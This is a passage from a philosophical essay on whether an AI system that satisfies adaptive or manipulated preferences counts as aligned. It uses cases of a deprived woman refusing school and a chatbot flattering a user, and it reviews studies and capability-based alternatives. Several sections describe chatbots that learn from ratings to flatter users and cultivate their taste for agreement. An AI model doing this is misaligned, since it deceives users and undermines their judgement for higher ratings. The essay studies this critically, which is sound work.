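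The live chat and the quarrel experiments involved different people, so comparing them can't show that a chatbot corrupted anyone's preference for honesty. A simpler explanation is that participants in the live chat wanted an honest opinion all along and thought they had got one. They often called the agreeable model objective, fair or honest, and people who talked to the critical model did so at about the same rate. A high rating would then reflect an old preference for honesty and a false belief that the answer was honest.

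That would still mislead a system that treats ratings as a record of what people want. The system would infer that they want agreement, just as a learner that doesn't know about the family's punishment in case A infers that the woman doesn't want training. The preference itself hasn't changed in either example.

The explanation also suggests a simple test. Researchers could show the man in case D two assessments of a stranger's business plan, one flattering and one frank, and ask which is more accurate and which kind he would rather receive about his own plan. If he picks the flattering one both times, he may want flattery because he mistakenly believes it is accurate. If he says the frank one is more accurate but would still rather receive the flattering kind, he really does prefer flattery.

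### Answers that change without any influence

If a researcher gave the man this test before and after months of flattery, any change in his answers might not be due to the flattery, because people change their answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues did so, and more often when a choice involved more trade-offs or when they used more of the patients' features to decide.

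Random changes can look like influence. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer frank answers at first and 40 prefer flattery, and 15% of each group switch for no particular reason. Then 9 people move towards flattery and 6 move away from it, a net gain of three for flattery with no chatbot involved. A study that only compared answers before and after people used a chatbot could mistake this small shift for the chatbot's influence.

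Careless answering doesn't explain all of the change in the kidney study. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model of each participant's decisions in every session, and a participant's models differed more the further apart the sessions were, though the relationship was weak. For the least steady participants, predictions based on earlier answers generally became less accurate over time. So an investigator can't assume that a slow change in preferences has an outside cause. Preferences about kidneys may be less settled than preferences about flattery, because most people have never had to choose who should get a kidney.

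A control group solves most of this. If 15% of people switch without the chatbot and 20% switch with it, the chatbot accounts for the difference of five percentage points. By the usual formula, a study needs about 900 people in each group to detect that difference four times out of five. If the question is so clear that only 6% switch on their own, about 480 per group are enough to detect the same five-point difference, so it helps to ask about choices that people find easy.

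Even then, the result describes the group. If the chatbot never stops anyone from switching, then 5 of every 20 users who switched would not have done so without it, but nobody can tell which five. A regulator might act on that result, but it would be poor grounds for telling a particular user that his new preference isn't his own.

### What would show that a system manipulated a preference

An adequate study needs to measure people's preferences before they use the system, compare users with a control group, follow users after they stop, and ask whether they stand by any change in their preferences. None of the main studies so far does all four.

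| Study | Measured before exposure | Comparison group | Follow-up after use stops | Asked whether people endorse the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The model, before training | Simulated users who were not gameable | No | No real users to ask | The model's behaviour |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | No, but chance decided who got which model | Yes, with a critical model | No | No | A belief and an intention |
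| Sharma and colleagues | No | No | No | Only if users volunteered regret | Beliefs and actions, with signs of reliance |
| Keswani and colleagues | Yes, over several sessions | Nobody used an AI adviser | Not applicable | No | Stated moral preferences, without AI influence |

Follow-up matters because a change in preference can be temporary. If the man in case D no longer minds frank answers a week after closing the chatbot, the effect is closer to a passing mood than to a new taste. The change is more durable if he still avoids them two months later.

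Researchers should ask the question about endorsement after they explain what the chatbot was doing. This would make Colburn's test for hidden influence measurable. Cheng and colleagues unintentionally came close to doing this. At the end of the live chat, they told all participants whether the model had been set up to agree or disagree, but participants had already answered the questions about their quarrel. Asking those questions again would have taken about a minute and shown how many people still thought they were in the right once they knew why the model had agreed with them.

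Researchers should also measure enjoyment separately from desire. Someone can reach for a chatbot more often while enjoying it less, as happens with cigarettes. Anyone judging by his hours of use would then wrongly conclude that the system satisfies him better every month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomised trials that track desire and enjoyment over time in people who talk to relationship-seeking AI, which jokes, talks about itself and claims to have feelings. The researchers control how strongly the model behaves this way by adjusting a multiplier on a pattern in its internal workings.

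Varying the dose like this gives better evidence than comparing one friendly chatbot with one cold one. If flattery causes a taste for flattery, people who get twice as much should usually change more, at least until the flattery becomes ridiculous. That pattern is hard to explain by chance or by an odd feature of one chatbot.

Even a study with all of this would show only that a chatbot changed people. To show that the system manipulated them in Carroll, Chan and colleagues' sense, researchers would also need evidence that it behaved as if it were pursuing the change. They could look for this by combining the two existing kinds of experiment. Some participants would use a model before it was trained on user feedback, and others would use the same model afterwards. If the second group developed a stronger taste for flattery, and the model flattered most in the conversations where flattery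 did most to build that taste, this would be strong evidence of manipulation.

It would be wrong to run such an experiment on anything serious. Williams and colleagues give both cost and ethics as reasons for using simulated people, and no ethics committee should allow a chatbot to encourage drug use to see who comes to like it. But researchers could study less serious preferences, such as whether people come to want shorter answers, more praise for their cooking, or the chatbot's opinion before their friends'. AI companies could do part of this work more easily than universities can. When they release an update, they could keep a random group of willing users on the old version for a few months and compare what the two groups want.

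The same design could test whether salary advice changes what women want. Born and colleagues showed that models advise women to ask for less, but did not test whether anyone then wants less. Researchers could ask women to rank pay, flexible hours and promotion before a month of career advice, and again some time after it ended.

This is much harder with people who have used an assistant since childhood. The man in case D liked frank answers before he used the chatbot, so researchers can compare his new taste with his old one. A girl whose assistant has always given her simple tasks and warm praise may never have formed any other expectations. She would have no earlier ranking to measure and no change to regret, so only a comparison with similar girls could show how the assistant had affected her.

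## Judging whether a system that satisfies such preferences is aligned

Suppose an ideal study of the chatbot in case D found that it had cultivated the man's taste for agreement. A preferentist could accept every result and still call the chatbot aligned, because the man now prefers agreement and gets it. Anyone who disagrees has to argue against defining alignment as the satisfaction of preferences.

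### The argument in premises

The objection rests on four claims that cannot all be true:

1. A system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences.
2. Some preferences are products of deprivation, oppression or manipulation.
3. Satisfying some of those preferences fails or wrongs the person who has them.
4. An aligned system does not fail or wrong the person it serves by succeeding at its aim.

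If claims 2 and 3 are true, a system could fail a person by satisfying her preferences. That system would be aligned according to claim 1 but not according to claim 4. Critics of preferentism accept claims 2, 3 and 4 and conclude that claim 1 is false.

Claim 4 refers to success in order to set aside ordinary mistakes, which every system makes. An assistant that books the wrong train because it misheard the destination has failed its user, but better speech recognition would fix that. In case A, the assistant may identify exactly what the woman wants and still fail her.

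Failing someone also differs from wronging her. The assistant fails the woman in case A if her life goes worse than it could have, and wrongs her if it denies her something she is owed. On Begon's account, a preference can be a good guide to one of these and a bad guide to the other. The argument only has to show that the assistant fails her or that it wrongs her.

The objection also requires "preferences" to mean the same thing in all four claims. If claim 1 is about what people would want with full information, and claims 2 and 3 are about what they actually choose, the four claims don't conflict. Several replies to the objection rely on this difference in meaning.

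### How Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan use adaptation

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. His objections to revealed preferences include adaptation, people's preferences for things that harm them, and their preferences about how others should live. He quotes Sen's remark that people who have had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, and concludes that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people "really want or deserve". A system that relies on preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination, even if it also uses people's stated intentions.

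"Really want" and "deserve" support different conclusions. If the woman in case A really wants to go to school but her choices don't show it, a preferentist can agree with Gabriel and look for better data about what she wants. If she doesn't want to go but deserves the chance, such data won't help.

Gabriel thinks that aligning AI with informed preferences would avoid many errors, but he sees two difficulties. First, the designer has to correct the preferences people show, so the system no longer learns only from what it observes. Second, as the philosopher David Hume argued, someone can know all the facts, reason well about how to get what she wants, and still want to harm herself or others.

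Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give more weight to the cases that informed preferences don't settle. Preferences can change through learning, reflection, adaptation, drift or deliberate choice. Learning and reflection leave a person better informed, but if her preferences drift, or an oppressive or addictive environment reshapes them, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the new preferences are more informed or rational than the old. Telling a system to satisfy her informed preferences then doesn't determine which of the two sets it should use.

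This version of the objection holds whenever the definition doesn't determine what the system should do, even if no one is harmed. The woman in case C, for example, may have been equally well informed before and after she trained herself to want little. A preferentist can answer that she wanted this change, so her earlier and later preferences both support leaving her alone. That answer works for her, but not for someone whose preferences drifted without her wanting them to.

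In Case A, this argument applies to only part of the change in the woman's preferences. A term at school would change them partly by showing her what school is like, and a preferentist could count that part as learning. Nobody knows how large the rest of the change would be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also limit the objection's scope by accepting that a system can safely learn and maximise a score in narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. The homework example seems doubtful, because a student who has learned to expect little may rate an undemanding tutor highly even when the task is narrow.

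### Whether deprived people prefer what they accept

Baber (2017) thinks claim 2 is mostly false of the women Nussbaum and Khader write about. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* argues that poor women who don't actively desire better conditions may still prefer them. Preferentism can therefore explain why they are badly off and gives a reason to improve their circumstances.

Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A person need not feel any longing for what she prefers, and may not even know that she prefers it. Preferences also form a ranking, so satisfying one of them shows only that she is better off than she would be with something lower down. Baber's ranking for Jayamma, the underpaid brick worker, is roughly

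better job, no frustration ≻ current job, no frustration ≻ current job, frustration

Jayamma can't get a better job, so she does the next best thing and avoids getting upset about the one she has. Baber compares this to her own diet. She no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would choose them over vegetables and tofu if they didn't make her gain weight. Having cheese that wasn't fattening would make her better off than losing the craving has.

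If Baber is right, preferentists already have grounds to condemn some of the systems that worry their critics. Suppose a job-matching assistant has a listing for a better-paid job but doesn't show it to Jayamma because she has never complained about her pay. This leaves her worse off, by her own ranking, than she needed to be. A preferentist can call the assistant misaligned because it wrongly treats what she puts up with as what she prefers.

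Baber's evidence is that people tend to take better options once they believe those options are available. Vasanti left her abusive husband after learning that her family would take her back. Baber also cites surveys in which the share of women who said a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013 in Nigeria, and from 39% to 10% over a similar period in Benin. She suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, because they didn't know that other people lived by different ones.

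That may be so, but the percentages would fall in the same way if women had sincerely accepted the beatings and then changed their minds. Baber's definition makes the two explanations hard to separate, because a woman who chooses differently once she is better informed counts as having preferred that option all along.

Baber gives an example of a real change of preference. During a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages grew attached to their captors, and one begged to leave with them. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences had changed, because they did not readily take the chance to escape. She thinks such changes are rare among both hostages and deprived women.

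The woman in case A resembles the hostages more than Jayamma, because she has turned down an offer of the better option. One refusal doesn't settle what she prefers, since, as Baber points out, people who have always been disappointed may reasonably doubt that an offer is real. But if she has watched her neighbours attend, has childcare, believes the offer and still says no, it is hard to maintain that she preferred school all along.

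Claim 2 requires only that some people are like her, so Baber's argument doesn't refute it. But the argument gives designers good reason to expect few such people, and a classifier that looks for rare cases will mostly flag the wrong people.

This defence also has drawbacks for preferentists. On Baber's account, a person's preferences cover options that nobody has offered her, and a log of what she accepted provides very little evidence about those. Baber also values autonomy only as a means of getting people what they prefer. She suggests that deceiving oneself may be a better way to avoid frustration than deliberately training oneself to want less, because it takes less effort. She could object to the flattery in case D if an informed version of the man would choose frank answers, but not on the grounds that the chatbot acted without his knowledge.

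### Whether satisfying the preference fails the person

Another reply accepts that the preferences are real but disputes claim 3. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the theory that a person's welfare consists in getting what she actually wants, whether or not she is well informed. Critics object that getting what they want is sometimes bad for people, citing desires that are ill-informed, poorly cultivated or artificially aroused. Heathwood argues that each kind of desire is either not really defective or defective in a way his theory can accommodate.

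On this theory, satisfying one desire can harm a person by frustrating others. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets the drink he wanted but is then too ill to do anything else he wanted to do that week. Similarly, if the man in case D loses his savings on a plan that the chatbot praised, the flattery has satisfied one of his preferences and frustrated many others. A preferentist who counts all of them can call the chatbot misaligned without appealing to any standard beyond the man's own preferences.

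It is harder to say what is wrong if the flattery doesn't interfere with anything else the man cares about. Heathwood's theory implies that he is no worse off, and that seems right if he only wants praise for his cooking.

The reply is less convincing in case A, at least when many people are involved. Suppose assistants across a district accept hundreds of refusals like the woman's, and officials close the classes because nobody seems to want them. The women's daughters grow up without a school and stop wanting one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* raises the question of whether satisfying women's deformed desires contributes to their oppression. Here it plainly does, but a count of people's final preferences might show no loss, because the preferences that would have revealed it have also adapted. Counting the daughters' earlier wish for a school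 would reveal the loss, but a preferentist then needs a reason to count wishes the daughters no longer have.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell accepts claim 1 but would build a machine that hesitates to take the woman's refusal at face value. He points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose, so his machine has to allow for the limits of human thinking. It can also learn from what people say, what they don't do, and how their society is organised. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give her more options.

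This is good news for the woman in case A, at least to begin with. Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to value school at 3 or at −1, and that staying at home is worth 0. A short trial would reveal which is true, at a cost to her of 0.1. If p is the probability that she would value school at 3, offering the trial is worth

3p − 0.1

because she can go home if she dislikes it. With p at 50%, the trial is worth 1.4.

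The woman then refuses a place. An assistant that uses the noisy-choice model with β = 1, and treats her refusal as a free and informed choice, lowers p to about 6%. The trial is still worth about 0.08, so the assistant offers it. After another refusal, p falls to about 0.4% and the trial's value becomes negative, so the assistant stops offering it. An assistant that knew she had never been inside a school should learn less from each refusal and keep the offer open for longer.

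Uncertainty therefore helps when her refusals are misleading evidence of what she wants, but not if she really values school at −1. The calculation also assumes that a trial reveals how much she values school. If the trial changes how much she values it, the assistant needs a rule for whether to satisfy her preferences from before the trial or after it.

Russell admits he has no answer to this. In his 2022 essay, he asks whether a machine should help a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine can't simply protect the preferences people start with, because newborn babies' preferences are nothing like adults'. He also finds it hard to explain how changing one's preferences could be rational, since it makes one's future self less likely to pursue what one wants now. Since Russell treats these as open problems, his position is better read as a research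 programme built on claim 1 than as a rebuttal of the objection.

### Correcting for ignorance

Defenders of informed preferences change claim 1 so that a system is aligned if it satisfies the preferences a person *would* have under better conditions. Murphy (1999) quotes two well-known definitions of those conditions. Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting one's desires with the relevant information. Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances.

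Railton's version handles case D well. A fully informed version of the man would know how easily praise sways him and what it has done to his judgement. He might still enjoy praise, but he would probably not want his actual self to keep craving it. In case A, a fully informed version of the woman would know what school is like and that her actual self has a farm to run. She might want her actual self to take evening lessons or to stay at home.

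Anita Superson's *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) argues that such tests don't solve the problem. They require things like full information and freedom from psychosis, but someone can meet these conditions and still have a deformed desire. The woman in case A might finish a term, enjoy it, and know what educated women earn and how her upbringing shaped her, yet still want to leave because she thinks a woman's time properly belongs to her husband. Her desire would rest on a low view of her own worth, which knowing the facts about schools, wages and her own past need not change.

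A defender could reply that she is wrong about how much she is worth, and that full information would include the truth about that. Baber makes a similar but more limited point when she suggests that many women are ignorant of other moral codes. But the woman may know that other people regard her as her husband's equal and think that they are mistaken. To correct her, the designer has to count "women are the equals of men" among the facts that a fully informed person accepts.

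Most readers will be happy to count it, and so is Superson. She adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that it is irrational for someone who appreciates her equal worth to adopt a deformed desire. This probably gives the right answer about the woman, but it does so by adding a moral standard that might never have followed from her own preferences. A preferentist who accepts this condition can keep using the word "preferences", but has conceded much of what the critics wanted.

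Some philosophers go further and hold that being rational requires having worthwhile aims. On their view, nobody could rationally spend a life counting blades of grass at the cost of their health and friendships. Gabriel notes that philosophers disagree about whether reason applies to aims at all and, if it does, which aims it requires. A designer who relied on such a theory would build one side of that dispute into the system.

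### Using "aligned" in a thin sense

One can also reject claim 4. Many researchers call a system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or organisation that runs it. Whether the operator wants something good is then a question for ethics. This thin sense is close to what Gabriel calls alignment with expressed intentions, and he quotes Jan Leike and colleagues, who ask how to create agents that act in accordance with the user's intentions. (The "thin values" that Li discusses are something else, namely values that come with little or no justification.)

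This avoids the objection completely, because "aligned" no longer implies that the system does the user any good. An employee can be loyal while carrying out a bad employer's wishes. Similarly, we could say that the chatbot in case D is aligned but that the company should never have built it.

The thin sense also preserves a distinction that engineers need, between a technical problem and bad intentions. Suppose one company tells its chatbot to give honest opinions, but training on ratings teaches the chatbot to flatter. Another company sets out to build a flatterer and succeeds. The users may suffer equally, but better training methods would help the first company's users and might leave the second company's users worse off, because its chatbot would become better at flattery.

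The drawback of this definition is that calling a system aligned no longer recommends it. If a company advertises an aligned assistant, buyers learn that the assistant tries to do what the company wants, which may have little to do with what they want. A regulator that required systems to be aligned in this sense would not help the man in case D if the company wanted him hooked, whereas under preferentism the user's own wishes at least counted.

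The thin sense of alignment has some of the same difficulty. Gabriel points out that very fast systems may have to act when no operator has given them clear directions, so somebody must choose what they do by default. In case A, somebody has to decide how often the assistant should repeat an offer after a refusal. The system may also influence its operator. If the man in case D runs his own chatbot and tells it to agree with him because months of praise have made him dislike criticism, the chatbot is aligned in this sense when it obeys. A defender can say that a system that tries to do what he wants wouldn't set out to change his wants. That rules out deliberate manipulation, but his wants could still change as a side effect.

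### Verdicts on the four cases

The table shows whether the assistant counts as aligned under each meaning of "aligned", assuming that it drops the subject of school in case A, stops suggesting treatments in case B, leaves the woman alone in case C, and keeps flattering the man in case D.

| Case | Revealed preferences | Stated preferences | Informed preferences | Thin sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
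| A: woman who declines school | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned if she would want school once she knew what it was like | Aligned if the programme wants it to take no for an answer, misaligned if the programme wants it to explain the offer first |
| B: contented disabled man | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned, unless learning more about the treatments would change his mind | Aligned if he is the operator, but misaligned if a clinic runs it and wants him to hear about treatments |
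| C: woman who trained herself to want little | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned if she is the operator, but misaligned if a shop runs it and wants her to buy more |
| D: user who wants agreement | Aligned | Misaligned if he asks for honest opinions, aligned if he asks for agreement | Misaligned if he would want frank answers once he knew what the flattery had done | Aligned if the company wants high ratings, misaligned if it wants honest advice |

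Judging the system by revealed preferences gives the same answer in every row, so it can't separate the cases that worry people from the rest. Judging by stated preferences works better in case D, because people who reward agreement may still ask for the truth, but it doesn't change the answer in case A.

Many readers will want to say that the system is misaligned in A and D and aligned in B and C. Judging by informed preferences comes closest to these verdicts, but it falls short if the woman's refusal or the man's taste for agreement survives full information, which is the possibility Superson describes. In the thin sense of alignment, all four verdicts depend on who the operator is and what the operator wants. A clinic's assistant that obeyed the man in case B would count as misaligned, even though most people would consider obeying him the decent thing to do.

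### What each case supports

Critics draw at least three conclusions from cases like these, and each claims more than the one before:

- Preferences are imperfect evidence of what is good for people or what they are owed.
- Satisfying a person's preferences is not sufficient for alignment.
- Preferences are not the target of alignment at all.

Case A, as it stands, supports only the claim about evidence. The woman has never been to school, so her refusal is weak evidence of what school would do for her, and a preferentist can agree that the assistant should find out more. The case would be evidence that satisfying preferences is not sufficient if she still refused once she knew everything relevant, and we still thought that the assistant would fail or wrong her by giving up. Readers who share Heathwood's view of welfare may doubt that giving up would fail her, but they should find it harder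 to deny that it would wrong her if it also meant that she lost her place.

Case B doesn't count against preferentism, but it shows that other people's suspicions about an adapted preference are imperfect evidence too. Case C shows that choices can be misleading, but once we know the woman's history, we have no reason to think that satisfying her preferences fails her.

Case D is the best argument that satisfying preferences is not sufficient for alignment. The chatbot could know exactly what the man wants and satisfy it completely, but it would have passed the test partly by changing him. The instruction to satisfy his preferences gives no reason to put his earlier or better-informed ones ahead of his current ones. A definition of alignment has to be right about systems that someone might build, so the case matters even though nobody has yet shown a real chatbot changing someone in this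 way.

None of the four cases shows that an AI system should aim at something other than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support that claim with a further argument, that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms. They conclude that the preferences a system collects are usually just information about what people care about, and that the system should aim to meet standards suited to its role.

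Cases B and C are reasons not to take this too far. When the man in case B tells his assistant to stop suggesting treatments, he is giving an instruction as well as evidence about his welfare. Even if a doctor could prove that treatment would make him happier, the decision would still be his, and the assistant should stop because he asked it to. Any standard that replaces preference satisfaction has to let people make such decisions for themselves.

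## Choosing a target other than preference satisfaction

A designer who rejects preference satisfaction as a target still needs another one. Deciding that the assistant in case A should do more than drop the subject of school is easier than deciding what it should tell the woman, how often it should ask, and when it should take no for an answer. Some researchers would aim at people's capabilities instead. Others would hold an assistant to the norms of its role, limit how far it may change anyone, or record what people value in more detail than a ranking of preferences allows.

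### Resources, functionings and capability sets

Sen's capability approach distinguishes what people have from what they can do with it. Resources include money, books or a place in a class. Functionings are what a person does and is, such as reading or being well fed. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to her, although she will live out only one of them. If two women own the same book but only one can read, the one who can read has an opportunity the other lacks, even if she never opens the book.

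London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's notation to build a model of helpful AI:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is a person's functionings, x is her resources, including information, and c is her characteristics, such as good eyesight or literacy. London and Heidari add s for her society, including its roads and its norms about who may go where. The way she chooses to use what she has is f. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she could reach by choosing different resources and uses. She can't choose c or s at any given moment, but over the years she can learn to read, campaign for change or move away.

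In case A, the woman's Q used to contain several ways of running a farm but no life that included school. The programme changes x by adding a place in a class. If her neighbours would shun her for taking it, the obstacle is in s, and a second free place would not help. A designer can use the formula as a checklist of what might be missing.

Some additions to Q matter much more than others, so London and Heidari turn to Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. These are being able to stay alive, to be healthy, to be physically safe, to think and imagine, to form emotional attachments, to reason about how to live (practical reason), to belong among other people, to live with animals and nature, to play, and to have some say over one's surroundings. London and Heidari set a minimum for each. A person's real freedom, Q*, is the set of lives in Q that meet every minimum, and they argue that everyone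 is entitled to have at least one life in Q*. The minimums can vary with a person's characteristics, because some disabilities put certain levels out of reach. They don't vary with wealth or society, so the woman in case A is owed no less because she grew up where nobody taught girls.

### When an assistant helps someone

Everyone shares the ten capabilities, but people want different lives. London and Heidari write v for a person's considered, well-informed values, and u for any other preferences she may act on, such as a passing craving. The function v scores a life separately on each thing she cares about, without adding up the scores. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something. Her maximal life plans are the available lives that no other is better than.

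Suppose the woman in case A cares about looking after her household and about her own independence.

| Life | Household | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 3 | 1 |
| Day classes | 1 | 3 |
| Evening lessons with childcare | 3 | 2 |

Neither staying at home nor day classes beats the other, so the model leaves that choice to her. Evening lessons beat staying at home.

The model has three kinds of benefit:

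- A weak benefit improves her options according to u, as when a smart speaker lets her play music without picking up her phone.
- Assistance to her real freedom improves what she can achieve on the central capabilities.
- Assistance to her life plans leaves her something at least as good, by v, as each of her maximal plans, and something better than at least one of them.

If staying at home was her only maximal plan, offering evening lessons supports her life plans, but offering only day classes doesn't, because attending them would mean giving up something she cares about.

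London and Heidari also state two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. It must not make a nonempty Q* empty, and it must leave her an option at least as good, by v, as each of her maximal plans. Forcing her into day classes would break the second condition. Forcing her into evening lessons would satisfy it, because those are better than staying at home. But meeting these conditions is not enough to make an interaction permissible, and the model's rules on paternalism would still forbid forcing her.

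The model's condition against emptying Q* doesn't cover people whose Q* is empty to begin with. If the minimum for thought includes some schooling, the woman in Case A was in that position before the programme arrived. According to a footnote, the minimal duty towards such people is not to make their access worse. An assistant could meet that duty even if it dropped the subject of school.

The formal definition of assistance to real freedom has a similar problem. It requires the new Q* to contain something better than some member of the old one, which is impossible if the old Q* is empty. Taken literally, the definition implies that nothing could assist a woman who starts below a minimum, although London and Heidari say that lifting someone over a minimum is the most significant benefit of all. They could repair the definition by counting any move from an empty Q* to a non-empty one as assistance.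 Opening the place would then help the woman, and withdrawing it later would wrong her.

It may still be right to give the only place to the neighbour who wants it, because her Q* may be empty too. London and Heidari's model doesn't rank people's claims against each other, and they leave that ranking to a theory of justice.

### Five ways of failing the man in case D

The man in case D gives high ratings to agreement, but his considered values may include having ideas that work. In the model's terms, the chatbot serves his u at the expense of his v. London and Heidari describe five wrongs that such a system, or the company behind it, might commit:

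- unjustified paternalism, which means limiting his options for his own good without sufficient justification
- coercion, which means using force or threats to narrow his choice
- deception, which means controlling his information so that he picks what someone else prefers
- exploitation, which means steering him for someone else's material gain, or on unfair terms
- domination, which means having enough power over him that he does what someone else wants, whatever his own values are

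If the chatbot's praise makes a weak business plan look better than keeping his job, it deceives him. If the company keeps the flattery because attached users pay for longer, it also exploits him. London and Heidari mention a related worry about social media platforms that profit from people's attention. Separating deception from exploitation is more informative than calling the chatbot misaligned, because the two have different remedies. Frank answers would end the deception, but the company might still be charging a dependent user unfairly.

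The diagnosis works only while v does not change. London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. Suppose the man now believes, on reflection, that a good life is one in which nobody contradicts him. Flattery then serves his v as well as his u, and the remaining objection is that it may push him below the minimum for practical reason. Likewise, if deprivation has lowered the v of the woman in case A, only her entitlement to the central capabilities gives the assistant a reason to offer her more than she wants.

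### Paternalism

An assistant that aims at capabilities may look paternalistic. If its designers have decided that people need schooling, it could treat the woman's refusal as an obstacle to overcome.

The standard reply, from Nussbaum, is that a person may decline an opportunity as long as she still has it. London and Heidari give the example of someone who works longer hours than she has to because she loves her job. She is free to rest, so respecting her means leaving her alone. Someone whose employer allows no rest lacks that freedom, and other people should try to change that. In case A, the programme has succeeded once the woman is really able to attend, even if she never does.

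This reply doesn't work for children, since a girl who declines to learn to read at seven won't have the option of reading a contract at twenty. London and Heidari restrict their model to competent adults. Even for adults they allow exceptions, such as restrictions on climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but only if the interference meets four conditions. They illustrate these with a woman who is so absorbed in conversation on a subway platform that she boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls her off. He is justified because

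1. he knows what she would choose by her own considered values,
2. she is missing a fact that would change her choice,
3. he has no time to tell her, and
4. pulling her off costs her less than the mistake would.

Secretly enrolling the woman in case A would fail the third condition, because the assistant can tell her what it knows instead. An assistant that works through conversation will seldom meet that condition, so it will rarely be justified in overriding anyone.

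The man in case D could also protect himself. London and Heidari approve of software that a person installs while sober to block messages they might send while drunk, because the user sets the limit and it is narrow and temporary. Similarly, before showing the chatbot his next plan, the man could tell it to be frank about anything that involves his savings, even if he later asks for encouragement.

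### Who writes the list, and how anyone would use it

Somebody still has to choose the ten capabilities and set the minimums. London and Heidari justify the list by an interest they think everyone has in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan for their own life. This is much less controversial than a complete theory of the good life, but it isn't neutral. A community that prizes obedience to tradition may not want its members revising their plans, and keeping that option open for one woman changes the community for everyone else. Sen himself has resisted fixing a list and prefers to leave the choice to public discussion.

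Choosing the list by public discussion brings back the problem of adaptive preferences, because people who never had a school may leave schooling off. Outsiders who write the list may make the opposite mistake and include things people can live well without, which is Barnes's complaint about how philosophers treat disability. People who have lived both with and without an opportunity are the best judges of it, though there may be few of them when a school has just opened.

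Comparing two sets of opportunities is hard. Counting options would rank a choice of ten soaps above a choice between a school and a clinic. Requiring one life to be at least as good as another on all ten capabilities avoids this problem but leaves most pairs unranked. If the ratings were independent and had no ties, one of two lives would rate higher on all ten in only 2 of 1,024 cases, or about 0.2%. Real ratings tend to rise together, since healthy people can do more of everything, but many pairs would remain unranked. A designer could weight the ten ratings and add them up, but that restores the single scale that London and Heidari reject because it lets gains in any part of a person's life offset losses in any other.

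The lack of a complete ranking matters less near the minimums. A woman who has never been able to attend a class clearly lacks something on the list. The approach helps less with finer questions, such as whether a village should spend its money on a second year of school or a better water pump.

Measurement is a problem even near the minimums, because records mostly show functionings, meaning what people actually do and are. A woman who stays at home despite having a place in a class looks the same in the data as one who has no place. Asking her whether she could attend isn't enough, since someone who has never seen a woman enrol may think she can't when she can, or that she can when she can't. Checking the obstacles directly is better, by finding out how far away the class is, who would mind her children, and what happened to the women who went. London and Heidari warn that they don't currently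 intend anyone to program their model into a computer and automate compliance with it.

### The good assistant

People already have some idea of what it is to help someone well without simply obeying her. A human adviser at the education programme would be bad at her job if she crossed off every woman who hesitated, and much worse if she enrolled them by force. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should meet this sort of standard, and they suggest what it might include:

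- The assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and doesn't carry conclusions from one part of her life over to another.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best.
- It respects her values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people too, so it may refuse to help her hurt them.

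In case A, this assistant would explain what the programme offers and then leave the choice to the woman. It would not infer from one refusal that she has no interest in learning anything. In case D, the man's wish to succeed matters more than his wish for praise that evening, so the assistant would give him an honest opinion of his plan, though it could do so kindly.

The standard depends on the assistant's role. If the woman tells a shop's assistant that she doesn't want exercise books, it should stop there. A public education programme exists partly to tell people what they are entitled to, so its assistant should clearly explain this to her at least once.

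Developers could train for this fairly directly by asking people to judge whether replies meet the standard. The system would still learn each user's preferences, but it would learn separately how to help someone who has them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They worry about simple majorities, because if most raters fail to notice a kind of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will probably repeat it. Among other things, they suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

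In case A, designers should apply that advice separately to the difficulties and the benefits of going to school. The women who grew up without a school know more than anyone about the gossip, the farm work and the in-laws, but less than most people about school, and some may think a good assistant would never mention it to a married woman. Designers should trust them about the difficulties of attending, and should also ask women who have attended how valuable it was. Otherwise the norms for the assistant could be as adapted as the preferences they replace. For example, villagers might think a good teacher is one who doesn't unsettle the girls.

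### A cap on how far a system may change people

Instead of saying what good help looks like, a designer could limit the damage by capping a system's influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose to compare a person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with her preferences under a baseline policy, π₀. Writing θₜ for her preferences at time t and d for a measure of distance, the divergence is

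Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The system may act only if

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

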